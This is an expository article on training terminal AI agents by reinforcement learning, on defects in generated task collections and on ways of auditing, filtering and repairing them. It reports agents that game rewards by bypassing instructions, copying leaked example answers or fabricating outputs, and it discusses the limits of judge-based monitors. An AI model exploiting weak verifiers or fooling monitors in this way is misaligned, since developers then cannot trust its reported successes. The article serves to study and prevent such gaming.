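# Unfiltered versus curated task collections in reinforcement learning for AI agents

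## How agents learn from generated tasks

An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, so that it can run a command, read the output and choose the next command. Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. This takes thousands of tasks, and developers now often have other language models write them. Many of these tasks are broken because some checks give credit for work the agent never did, and others mark correct work as wrong. Developers can train on the whole collection, or first remove or fix the broken tasks. Most of the evidence on whether this extra effort produces a better agent, and how, concerns terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer's command line.

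### One task from start to finish

One such task comes from TMax, a collection that Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) present in *TMAX*. The agent must fix a C++ program that analyses backups. The program should read metadata about the links between datacentres, build a graph of the valid links, find the path with the lowest total delay between two datacentres, and write that path to a file. The agent must use C++ throughout and may not use a separate Python or Bash program.

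The agent works inside an environment, which consists of the sandbox, files and tools for that task. The sandbox is usually a container, a small isolated Linux system that can be rebuilt from scratch for every attempt using a short build file (a Dockerfile). Software called the harness passes the model's commands to the environment and returns the output. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple harness. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one command, the container runs the command, and the harness adds the output to the conversation. This continues until the model declares the task done or reaches the turn limit, which is 16 in training.

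In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) went step by step through one rollout, or complete attempt, of the backup task. The agent edited and compiled the C++ program and ran it repeatedly, but every run timed out. It then wrote a second program in Python, which found the right path and saved it in the required file. The agent noted both results in its own text.

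Then the verifier ran. A verifier is the program or model that checks the result and returns the reward, and here it was a set of tests. The tests checked whether an executable file was in the expected place and, separately, whether the answer file contained the right answer. No test ran the executable, so the agent received a reward of 1, the same as a working C++ program would have received.

That is a false-positive reward, given although the agent had not done the intended task. A false negative occurs when the agent does the task as instructed but gets no reward. Yao and colleagues give an example from the same collection, in which the agent had to repair a Rust text-processing program so that it kept only the letters a to z and spaces. The agent's program produced exactly the right output and passed both tests of that output. A third test failed because it searched the source code for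 the literal string "is_alphabetic", and the agent had used "is_ascii_alphabetic", a function that arguably fits the instruction better. The reward was 0, because Yao and colleagues give a reward of 1 only when every test passes.

Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The Python detour is a mild case. In a more blatant one, the task asked for a C++ scanner to inspect three binary files, and the instruction included an "example" output that was the correct answer for those files. When its scanner did not work reliably, the agent copied the three lines into the results file and got full reward. Reward hacking and false-positive rewards overlap but are not the same. An agent also gets a false-positive reward if the tests miss a bug in its program, even when it used no trick.

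### Why developers generate tasks

Writing tasks by hand is slow, and Gandhi and colleagues argue that manual curation is expensive and that existing benchmarks offer at most hundreds of tasks, far too few for reinforcement learning. Records of real terminal work could be another source, but Ivison and colleagues describe them as often scarce or proprietary. A language model can write a task for the price of a few model calls.

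Gandhi and colleagues generate a task in four steps. First, a model writes an instruction, together with private notes on the exact file contents and end state. It then writes the container recipe and a set of tests for the starting state, and gets up to three rounds to correct the recipe if those tests fail. Next, it writes the final tests, which must fail in the untouched container. Last, OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times, and the task is kept if at least one attempt passes. This last step removes about half the candidates and leaves 3,255 tasks. The result is a task pool, a collection of training tasks that each have an instruction, an environment and a verifier.

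Ivison and colleagues focus more on the mix of tasks. They define each task by drawing from nine lists, including the field, the programming language, the number of commands it should take and the kind of test. Google's Gemini-3-Pro then writes the files. Their current pool has 13,565 tasks.

In both pipelines, a model writes both the instruction and the tests, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. The automatic checks of Gandhi and colleagues detect tests that pass before any work is done and tasks that a strong model cannot solve. They would not detect the problem with the backup task, because its tests fail at the start, when the answer file does not exist yet, and a capable agent can then pass them with or without a working C++ program. A strong model's success proves that the reward is reachable, but it does not prove that the reward measures the right thing.

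### From reward to learning

A success on a task that the agent always solves should change the agent very little, and a success on a task that it nearly always fails should change it a lot. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with an expected reward. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate that expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, drops the second network, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. It runs a group of rollouts on the same task and compares them with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

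$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens (pieces of text) in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model.

Yao and colleagues use groups of eight. Suppose one rollout succeeds and seven fail. The mean is 1/8 = 0.125. With the population form of the standard deviation, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out for GRPO, the deviation is

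$$\sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2}{8}} \approx 0.331$$

The success therefore gets 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would have got +1 and each failure −1. Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages on tasks where nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed.

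If seven rollouts of the backup task struggle with the C++ program until they run out of turns, and one earns the reward by switching to Python, the formula gives the forbidden switch an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven attempts to follow the instruction −0.38. A rollout that takes a shortcut gets the largest advantage when no other rollout in the group has found it. The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so it reinforces every step that led to the reward, including early steps that followed the instruction.

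False-negative rewards work differently. If the verifier rejects all eight rollouts, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group uses computing time without changing the agent. The same holds if the verifier accepts everything. Under this formula, the agent learns something wrong from a defect only when the defect gives rollouts in the same group different rewards. In the Rust task, that would happen if only some rollouts used the function name in the test, and the agent would learn a slightly arbitrary preference between two functions. That looks much less harmful than learning to bypass the instruction, though a verifier that rejects the more careful of two solutions could do real damage.

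Many training systems use soft filtering, which discards groups in which all rewards are equal and draws new tasks to replace them. Ivison and colleagues do this with groups of 32 rollouts. They describe their advantages as "centered", which normally means subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. One success in eight would then get +0.875 and each failure −0.125. The signs stay the same, so training still reinforces a successful shortcut and discourages honest attempts that fail, but rare successes get less extra weight.

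Before reinforcement learning, developers often apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate recorded demonstrations by predicting them token by token. No verifier checks the demonstrations during SFT, so the model also learns from those that failed their task, unless someone has filtered them out beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so it can find shortcuts that nobody demonstrated.

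Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matters most for weak models, because a model that never succeeds earns zero reward on every attempt and gives reinforcement learning nothing to reinforce. Yao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 78,000 demonstrations, which raised its average over four benchmarks from 5.7 to 12.5 points. Ivison and colleagues found that training on existing demonstrations made the newer Qwen 3.5 models worse, so they went straight to reinforcement learning.

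Yao and colleagues hypothesise that SFT and earlier training supply single skills, such as running a test suite, while reinforcement learning shapes habits that span many steps, such as checking a result before finishing. If so, the verifier matters a great deal, because it determines which habits are rewarded. Their evidence is suggestive and mostly correlational. Twelve features of an agent's behaviour predicted success on a task fairly well (0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a list of the skills it used predicted success only slightly better than chance (about 0.55). But when they directly rewarded checking before finishing, one of the most predictive habits, the agent checked more often and scored no better.

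### Three things that "quality" can mean

A high-quality task pool may be one whose verifiers are valid, meaning that they reward the agent if and only if it has done the task. Neither the backup task nor the Rust task has a valid verifier.

Quality can also mean suitable difficulty, which depends on the agent as much as on the task. If an agent solves a task once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a success only about 8% of the time, and a group of 32 about 28% of the time. At a success rate of one half, nearly every group contains both successes and failures. Researchers often measure difficulty by pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Ivison and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on samples from several pools and found a pass@8 of 60% on their own tasks and 95% on those of Gandhi and colleagues. Easy tasks also waste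 computing time. Late in training, filling a batch from the easier pool took seven times the minimum number of rollouts, because the agent solved so many tasks on every attempt.

The third meaning is variety. Ivison and colleagues measure it with a balance score, $\exp(H)/N$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution of tasks over $N$ categories. A perfectly even spread scores 1. A pool with all its tasks in one of nine fields would score 1/9, or 0.11. Their pool scores 0.997 over fields, and SWE-Smith, a large pool of bug-fixing tasks, scores 0.146.

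A pool can be strong on one of these and weak on another. TMax was designed to have an even spread, but its first release still needed extensive repair. Invalid tasks are also hard to distinguish from difficult ones, since a task that no agent ever passes may be very hard or may have a verifier that rejects every correct solution. Yao and colleagues remove tasks with visible defects, then every task that GPT-5.4 fails twice in a row. The remaining pool is both more valid and easier, so a gain from training on it could come from either change.

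### What "hurts" can mean

Developers can improve a pool of tasks in several ways. Hard filtering removes tasks before training, leaving a curated subset. The selection is often based on grades from an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates each task against written criteria. Repair keeps the task and rewrites its defective instruction, environment or verifier. Studies of whether unfiltered tasks hurt therefore address different questions, depending on which sets of tasks they compare.

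Yao and colleagues compared an agent trained on about 3,500 random tasks from TMax with one trained on their curated subset of the same size. Because the two sets are the same size, "hurts" means that an agent learns less from the average unfiltered task than from the average curated one. Training on either set may still improve the agent.

Ivison and colleagues also compared their curated subset with the whole pool, which is about four times as large. This is closer to the choice a developer faces, because filtering leaves fewer tasks. "Hurts" is a stronger claim in this comparison, because it means the agent would do better without the extra tasks even though some of them are sound. How to interpret such a result depends on the length of training. With 500 steps of eight tasks each, a run learns from 4,000 groups, which is less than a third of the number of tasks in the pool. In a run that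 short, the extra tasks mostly take the place of vetted ones. In a longer run, the agent might learn all it can from a small subset and do better with the larger pool.

Ivison and colleagues compared the same pool of tasks before and after repair. The topics and the number of tasks stay nearly constant, so this design comes closest to isolating the effect of the verifier. It doesn't fully isolate it, because a stricter test also makes a task harder. In this comparison, "hurts" refers to the harm from leaving known defects in place.

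Unlike all of these comparisons, the one Ivison and colleagues made for 13 pools used the model without any reinforcement learning as its baseline. Only this comparison can show that a pool "hurts" in the everyday sense, meaning that the agent ends up worse than it started. For example, an agent might score 10 points before training, 15 after training on the whole pool and 18 after training on a curated subset. Training on the whole pool leaves it three points below the curated result but five points above its starting score. Reporting only the three-point difference can make a useful pool sound harmful.

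### The benchmarks

Studies measure these differences on held-out benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that the agent did not train on. Six of them recur in this literature:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which people wrote and checked by hand, in fields from system administration to scientific computing. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues describe the benchmark in *Terminal-Bench*.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a revision of the same 89 tasks, in which Terminal-Bench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, fixed 28 of them.
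- Terminal-Bench Lite has 100 tasks in general command-line and software work, gives partial credit, and is easier for small models.
- Terminal-Bench-Pro has 200 tasks in software engineering, systems, debugging and data, each of which the agent passes or fails.
- TerminalWorld-Verified has 200 manually reviewed tasks from the larger set that Chu, Hu and colleagues built for *TerminalWorld* (2026) out of recordings of real terminal sessions.
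- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each of which asks for a fix to a real problem in an open-source Python project. Ivison and colleagues use it to test whether terminal training carries over to other work.

The 28 repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 show that human checking does not remove every defect. One task required a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for the dialect of a different system, Spark. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, the repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and left their ranking almost unchanged. Scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 are therefore not comparable, but a comparison of two agents on the same version is probably still valid.

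Small differences in score also call for caution. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, one task is worth 1.1 points, and Ivison and colleagues report standard errors of up to about two points over three runs. The harness can matter more than the training data. Their 9-billion-parameter agent scored 65.6 on Terminal-Bench Lite with their own harness and 46.1 with another, Terminus-2. A benchmark score also does not distinguish an agent that cheats from one that fails, because a sound verifier gives both zero.

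The agents in these training studies are also small, mostly between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent scores 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% in September 2026, according to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The benchmark's maintainers have since moved to version 4.0.

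## Defects found in generated task collections

The backup task and the Rust task come from a pool of more than 14,000 tasks, and two examples are too few to show how common such faults are. Developers usually run some checks on a pool before they release it. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model grade each task on five aspects, including the quality of its success criteria, and kept only tasks that scored at least 4 on all five. They then ran the tests in the untouched sandbox, where every test had to fail. If a test crashed or passed, a model rewrote it, and they dropped the task after three unsuccessful rounds.

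As with the backup task, tests that fail in an untouched sandbox can still pass when the agent has not done the work. Several groups have checked finished pools for such faults.

### Three pools graded by a language model

Yao and colleagues audited three pools of terminal tasks. For each task, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the instruction, the tests and the files that define the environment. Without running anything, GPT-5.4 judged whether a competent agent that followed the instruction faithfully could understand the task and pass the tests, and assigned the task exactly one of eight labels.

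The label "clean" has a demanding definition. The instruction must be sufficient on its own, a correct solution must pass, and the tests must check the answer itself, either by working it out from the input or by comparing it with a correct stored answer. Tests that check only the form of the output do not qualify. A very hard task can still be clean. The other seven labels each name a defect:

- Verifier too weak: the tests pass although nobody has solved the task. One task asked for a script that reads several service configurations and builds a report from them. The tests never run the script. They look for certain fixed lines in the finished report, which an agent could type in by hand.
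- Mismatch between instruction and verifier: an agent that follows the instruction fails. One instruction told the agent to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080, and the tests searched the configuration for a pattern that matches only the short form, 8080.
- Mismatch between instruction and environment: something the task needs is missing. One task asked the agent to audit a service's source code in a folder that the setup leaves empty.
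- Answer leak: the instruction or a file in the sandbox gives the answer away. One task required the agent to combine evidence from a video, a program file and recorded network traffic, while a file called ground_truth.json listed the three events it was supposed to find.
- Ambiguous instruction: a necessary detail is missing, so two reasonable readings lead to different outputs, and the tests accept only one.
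- Trivial task: the agent only has to write a constant or copy a file.
- Other: for example, the tests crash, or the task needs a network connection that the container lacks.

Weak verifiers and leaked answers lead to false-positive rewards. Mismatches and ambiguous instructions mostly lead to false-negative rewards.

GPT-5.4 labelled 35.8% of the 14,399 TMax tasks clean and 40.4% too weakly verified. The clean share was much lower in the other two pools, TermiGen and TerminalTraj. A chain of models wrote and validated TermiGen's tasks, starting from short prompts. Of these, 10.1% were clean, 51.4% had weak verifiers and 19.6% had a mismatch. TerminalTraj's builders turned code repositories into tasks, of which 3.3% were clean and 67.2% had weak verifiers.

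These figures measure how suitable the pools are for reinforcement learning, but not all of the pools were built for that purpose. TermiGen, as Yao and colleagues note, used its environments to collect demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. A weak verifier does less harm there because no reward depends on it.

### How far to trust the labels

To see whether another judge would agree with GPT-5.4's labels, Yao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 regrade 120 of the TMax tasks. They drew 15 tasks from each of the eight labels, removed the labels and shuffled the tasks.

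The two models chose the same label for only 22.5% of the tasks. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a task can have several defects and the rubric allows only one label. In one task, the agent had to recover a matrix from a voice memo, but the sandbox also contained the reference program with the matrix in it. It is labeled "trivial", but "answer leak" would fit just as well.

For a developer who wants to filter a pool, the important distinction is between clean and defective. On that, the two models agreed about 100 of the 120 tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-5.4 had called 105 of the 120 defective, so a second judge that condemned every task without reading it would have agreed on 105. The two kinds of label need separate treatment:

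| GPT-5.4's label | Tasks | Opus 4.8: defective | Opus 4.8: clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 105 | 94 (90%) | 11 (10%) |
| Clean | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 (40%) |

Most of the "defective" labels were correct, but most of the "clean" labels were not. This matters a great deal for curated subsets, which consist entirely of tasks labeled "clean".

GPT-5.4 passed about 5,150 TMax tasks. If 60% of them have a defect, then about 3,090 are defective and about 2,060 are sound. The same sample gives a rough defect rate for the whole pool, with the 64.2% of tasks that GPT-5.4 rejected and the 35.8% that it passed each weighted by how often Opus 4.8 found a defect:

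$$0.642 \times 0.895 + 0.358 \times 0.60 \approx 0.79$$

By Opus 4.8's standard, filtering lowered the share of defective tasks from about 79% to about 60%. It also discarded some good tasks, nearly a thousand if a tenth of the rejected tasks were good.

These estimates are uncertain. Nine out of fifteen gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 80% for the true share. The sample also contains equal numbers of each defect, but weak verifiers are far more common than the others in the pool, so the 90% agreement on defective tasks may not hold for the whole pool. The real defect rates could be lower if Opus 4.8 is too strict, or higher if both models overlook the same faults.

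Removing the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice then cut the 5,150 to about 3,500. If the 60% figure is right, the defective share of this final subset is between about 41%, if all of the roughly 1,650 removed tasks were defective, and about 88%, if none were. The true share is probably well inside that range, since this step removes both impossible tasks and fair ones that are merely hard. It doesn't address weak tests and leaked answers, which make a task easier to pass, so defects that give false-positive rewards should make up a larger share of those that remain.

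A training experiment that compares random TMax tasks with the curated subset compares a pool with many defects to one with fewer. If the curated tasks produce better results, those results may understate what a pool without defects would achieve.

### A harsher audit of the same pool

Ivison and colleagues later audited TMax, which they had built. They used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade 14,601 tasks with the eight labels from Yao and colleagues. The model labelled 76.4% of the tasks as too weakly verified and 10.9% as leaking the answer. Only 1,125 tasks (7.7%) were clean. Because of these results, the team had the same model repair most of the pool.

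The share of clean tasks was 35.8% in one audit and 7.7% in the other. A difference in the task pool is the least likely explanation, because the two versions differ by only 202 tasks, or 1.4%. That is too few to produce a 28-point gap unless someone also rewrote many of the other tasks in between.

The wording of the rubric probably matters more. Yao and colleagues call a verifier too weak if it passes a solution that doesn't solve the task, such as a made-up answer in the right format. Ivison and colleagues call it too weak if it doesn't fully test the final state, so that an agent can pass without completing everything. This second kind of weakness is much easier to demonstrate, because the longest TMax tasks take 30 to 60 commands and few test suites check every consequence of that much work. The rubrics also define leaks differently. Ivison and colleagues count tests that are present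 in the starting environment, while Yao and colleagues mention only material that reveals the expected answer.

The choice of judge also affects the result. The check with Opus 4.8, which used the original eight labels, implies that about 21% of TMax is clean under the same weighting as before. A change of judge alone would then account for about half of the gap. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and Opus 4.8 is a different judge from GPT-5.6 Sol.

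A newer model may find more real ways around a test, or it may just raise more false alarms. Neither audit compares its labels with grades from human experts, so neither can distinguish the two. The percentage of clean tasks therefore depends partly on the judge and the rubric, and comparing percentages across audits makes little sense. Yao and colleagues' ranking of the three pools is more reliable, because one model graded all three by the same definitions.

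### Running a known solution

Another way to audit a task is to run it. Prime Intellect, a company that provides infrastructure for training agents, did this for several pools of software-engineering tasks, most of which ask the agent to fix a bug in an existing project. Such tasks often come with a reference solution, the change that the project's developers made. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes checking that the tests pass when the reference solution is applied and fail when the code is left unchanged. The company repeated failed runs up to ten times to separate tests that always fail from tests that fail only sometimes.

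| Pool | Tasks before | Tasks after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80.4% |

The rates vary widely, and much of the variation reflects each pool's history. The R2E-Gym tasks were already a curated selection, and most of the 56 that failed had tests that depend on timing or a network connection. The SWE-Lego tasks had already been solved. Multi-SWE covers seven programming languages, and some of its tasks counted as solved without any edits. For SWE-rebench-V2, the company dropped entire languages because their container images were broken, so the 80% is a poor measure of the quality of individual tests.

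Apart from those last two pools, the losses are much smaller than in the audits by language models. One reason is that these tasks come from real projects, often with tests written by the projects' developers, whereas a model wrote both the tasks and the tests in TMax. The main reason is that the checks are much less strict. They try only one correct solution and one empty one, while a language-model judge looks for any wrong solution that might pass and any correct one that might fail.

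The backup task would pass both of Prime Intellect's checks, because neither includes anything like the Python detour. The standards also give very different results for TMax. Prime Intellect reports that all 14,600 TMax sandboxes started and set up correctly, but GPT-5.6 Sol found a defect in 92% of essentially the same tasks.

Running a reference solution also cannot reveal tests that are too narrow. Tests from a real project often check details of the original fix, such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that fixes the bug differently fails these tests, while the original fix passes them by definition. Prime Intellect acknowledges this limitation. Running the reference solution can also miss leaks. In R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE, the original containers leave grading files where the agent can read them, and Prime Intellect now hides these files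 until scoring begins.

Still, execution catches some faults that a reader easily misses. Yao and colleagues describe a TMax task that asks for the value of (1 − e^(−x)) × p. For x = 2.99 and p = 0.7, the correct answer is 0.664799, but the tests require 0.664815, so they reject it. Running a correct program through the tests would expose the error, which a judge would notice only by doing the arithmetic.

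### How well models write verifiers

Most of the defects in generated pools arise when a model writes the tests. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write tests for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. In 95 tasks, the agent must call the right functions with the right arguments. In another 80, the agent works in a simulated system, such as a shop's database, and usually has to leave that system in the right state. In the remaining 47, it must change a program.

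For each task, a model received the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, and wrote a program that returns pass or fail. Yin and colleagues ran these programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions that they had already classified. Of these, 1,566 were valid, mostly variants that did the task in another form or by another route. The other 3,427 were invalid and included ordinary mistakes and 798 deliberate attacks, such as solutions that fabricate a sign of success.

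The 19 models' verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with verifiers that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions, rejected 94.6% of invalid ones and accepted 7.4% of the attacks. The models did worst on tasks with a simulated system, where their verifiers accepted 27.7% of valid solutions on average. Those tasks are probably the closest to terminal work, because the verifier often has to judge what the agent leaves behind.

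The typical error here is rejecting correct work, whereas the audits of finished pools mostly found verifiers that accept incorrect work. The two findings conflict less than they seem to.

Most of the false rejections came from verifiers that reject everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers, depending on the settings, failed every solution they received, and these accounted for more than 93% of the false rejections. One of them, for a banking task, had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query the task allowed. It rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. The model had tried to test the verifier on its own solution, but that solution did not include the query, and the test never returned a pass anyway.

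Gandhi and colleagues keep a task only if a strong model passes it at least once, which removes any verifier that rejects everything. Based on the averages published by Yin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's other verifiers accepted an estimated 92% or more of valid solutions and rejected roughly 89% to 93% of invalid ones. Checking that a task can be solved therefore removes most false rejections but does not reduce false acceptances. Pools that have passed such a check should contain mainly weak verifiers, which accept some invalid solutions.

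The two kinds of study also measure verifiers differently. Yin and colleagues measured the share of wrong solutions that a verifier rejects, while a judge in an audit looks for a single wrong solution that would pass. If a verifier rejects 19 out of 20 wrong solutions, it scores 95% on Yin and colleagues' measure, but a judge may well call it "too weak". The judge's test is often more relevant to reinforcement learning, because an agent makes thousands of attempts and has many chances to find a wrong solution that passes.

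Tests from established benchmarks have defects too. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of confirmed faults in the original verifiers. These included all 37 of the Terminal-Bench tasks they had chosen, 35 of them because a single bug made the program that reads the test results count skipped tests as passed. One mistake in shared code can therefore make dozens of tasks defective.

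### From a defect to a lesson

An audit examines a task before any agent has trained on it, and the defects it finds may not affect training. One TMax task asks for a C program that watches a folder and processes log files as they arrive, using several specified system functions. Its tests check that a process with the right name is running and that the output files contain the right counts, but not that the program is written in C or uses the specified functions. Yao and colleagues list the task as an example of a weak verifier. An agent that writes the C program as instructed correctly gets full reward, so the weak tests cause no harm if every successful rollout does this.

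A leaked answer has no effect on training if no rollout opens it, and the agent learns nothing from a test that rejects every solution. Audits give these tasks the same labels as tasks whose flaw an agent would find within its first few commands. They also grade each task only once, although a task's effect may depend on the agent. For example, an agent that can write the C program a task asks for has less need of a shortcut than one that can't.

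The number of defects in a task collection is loosely tied to the result of training on it. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 92% of the tasks in the unrepaired TMax pool as defective, yet the agent that Ivison and colleagues trained on that pool still finished well above its starting score.

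## How tasks are filtered, repaired and monitored

An agent can improve even when many of its training tasks are faulty, but developers still put a lot of work into cleaning their tasks, partly because nobody can predict which faults an agent will run into. They can have a model read each task, have an agent attempt it, rewrite what is broken, or monitor training. Most of these methods are good at finding tasks that no agent can pass, but far fewer find tasks that an agent can pass without doing the work.

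### Reading the task

The judge that Yao and colleagues used never starts a sandbox, so it uses little enough compute to run on a whole pool. It catches contradictions in the text, such as a test that looks for a file at a different path from the one in the instruction. It misses faults that appear only when the task runs, and it passed many tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected when regrading them.

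Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more resource-intensive way to check tasks. The company trains open-weight models, and its first, Beam, has 501 billion parameters. For software-engineering tasks, a first set of judges checks each part of the task against its own criteria: whether the problem statement gives away the solution, whether the tests allow other correct solutions, and whether the command that runs the tests hides failures. A second, stricter review checks whether an agent could work out every tested requirement from the information it is given, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. The judge in this review does not see the reference solution, because an unclear instruction looks clearer to a reader who already knows the answer.

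The review puts each of the three questions to the model three times, and a single negative verdict removes the task. Suppose, for illustration, that each call has a 50% chance of detecting a certain flaw. Three independent calls then catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if each of the nine calls wrongly rejects a sound task 5% of the time, the review discards 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of the sound tasks. Both numbers are probably too high, because repeated calls to one model tend to make the same mistakes. The rule still catches more flaws but discards more sound tasks, so it suits a company with millions of candidate tasks better than a university group with 14,000.

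Reflection also uses two judges that can run code. One looks for ambiguity. Where practical, it writes an alternative solution that fits the visible instruction and shows that the tests reject it. The other looks for weak tests. It lists the requirements before opening the hidden tests, matches each requirement to a test, and then tries to write an incomplete solution that passes. This takes a full agent session per task, but it can produce a wrong solution that passes the tests, which is much better than a label because anyone can rerun it.

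For terminal tasks, the company's judge applies more than 15 checks. Human experts compare its verdicts with the intent of each check, and the company revises the definitions when new faults turn up. In one batch of generated tasks, for instance, the agent was supposed to study a "black-box" program only by observing its behaviour, but it could also take the program apart. A judge that uses a rubric will mostly find the kinds of fault the rubric already covers.

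### Solving the task

Developers can also check a task by running scripts in its sandbox. Reflection requires a script with the reference solution to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that does nothing to earn zero in all five. Repeating the runs catches only some unstable tests, because a test that wrongly fails one run in five on average still has a 33% chance of passing all five. As with Prime Intellect's checks of bug-fixing tasks, the reference script also tries only one way to complete the task.

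A reference agent tries more routes. Gandhi and colleagues allowed o3 sixteen attempts at each task, and Yao and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 two. These look like the same check with different budgets, but they select rather different tasks. If the reference agent passes with probability $p$ on each attempt, the task survives $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Chance of passing per attempt | Kept after 2 attempts | Kept after 16 attempts |
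|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 36% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% | over 99.9% |

The filter removes most tasks that are fair but hard for the reference agent if the agent gets two attempts at each task. If it gets sixteen, the filter keeps more than half of the tasks that the agent passes once in twenty attempts on average, and nearly all of those that it passes once in five.

The formula also applies to passes earned by a shortcut. Suppose a missing file makes a task impossible as written, but one attempt in twenty produces a made-up output that the tests accept. That task has a 56% chance of entering a pool filtered with sixteen attempts and a 10% chance with two. Allowing more attempts keeps more hard tasks, but it also lets in more tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Gandhi and colleagues do not describe checking how o3 passed.

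The checks also differ in the total number of attempts. About half of the candidates failed the o3 check and 3,255 remained, so there must have been roughly 6,500 candidates and 104,000 attempts. Yao and colleagues ran their judge first and sent only the tasks it passed to GPT-5.4, which took about 10,300 attempts at most.

Any such filter limits the pool to tasks the reference agent can solve. This hardly matters for an 8-billion-parameter agent learning from tasks GPT-5.4 can solve, but it matters a great deal for a company trying to train a model beyond the current best. Reflection discards terminal tasks that a strong model fails repeatedly, but acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible. Yao and colleagues likewise say that the tasks they removed at this step were either too hard or incompatible with their infrastructure.

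For mathematics and science questions, Reflection also compares two solvers. It drops questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one, since the answer key is then more likely to be wrong. A simple solvability check would keep such a question as long as a solver sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key. The same comparison should work for terminal tasks, but it would require running a second agent.

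### Reading the attempts

Reading an agent's rollouts can show whether it passed a task by taking a shortcut. Reflection has a judge check the reference agent's successful rollouts for reward hacking and for problems with the environment, such as missing tools, that may have hindered the agent. Shen, Huang and colleagues also have a judge read rollouts for *SETA* (2026), a collection of terminal tasks.

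Reading transcripts should work well on a case like the backup task, where the agent noted the switch to Python in its own text. It works less well when the shortcut looks like ordinary work. A clean transcript also proves little about the task itself, because it shows only that one agent did the work properly on one attempt. The agent in training will make many more attempts and may be worse at solving the task honestly. Reading also takes work because the rollouts are long. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview averaged 31.5 turns per TMax task.

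The judge can also work during training. In Reflection's software-engineering tasks, a judge examines every submission that passes the tests and gives zero reward to any that it classifies as a successful hack. For example, if one rollout in a group of eight solves the task honestly, one cheats and six fail, the advantage formula gives the honest and cheating rollouts +1.73 each without the judge. If the judge catches the cheating, the honest rollout gets +2.65 and the cheating one gets −0.38, the same as the failures. If the cheating rollout was the only one to pass, all eight rewards become zero and the group has no effect on training.

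The judge is then part of the verifier, so its mistakes become errors in the reward. If it labels an unusual but correct solution a hack, the agent receives a false-negative reward. An agent rewarded only for work the judge accepts also has an incentive to produce work that looks right to the judge, whether or not it is correct.

Other judges at Reflection look at the groups in which every rollout failed. They try to determine whether the cause is a hard task, incomplete requirements, a broken sandbox or a grading error. These groups are useless for training, but they are a good place to look for broken tasks.

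### Repairing the task

Filtering is wasteful. Yao and colleagues kept about 3,500 of 14,399 TMax tasks, or 24%. Ivison and colleagues, who repaired the pool, kept 93%.

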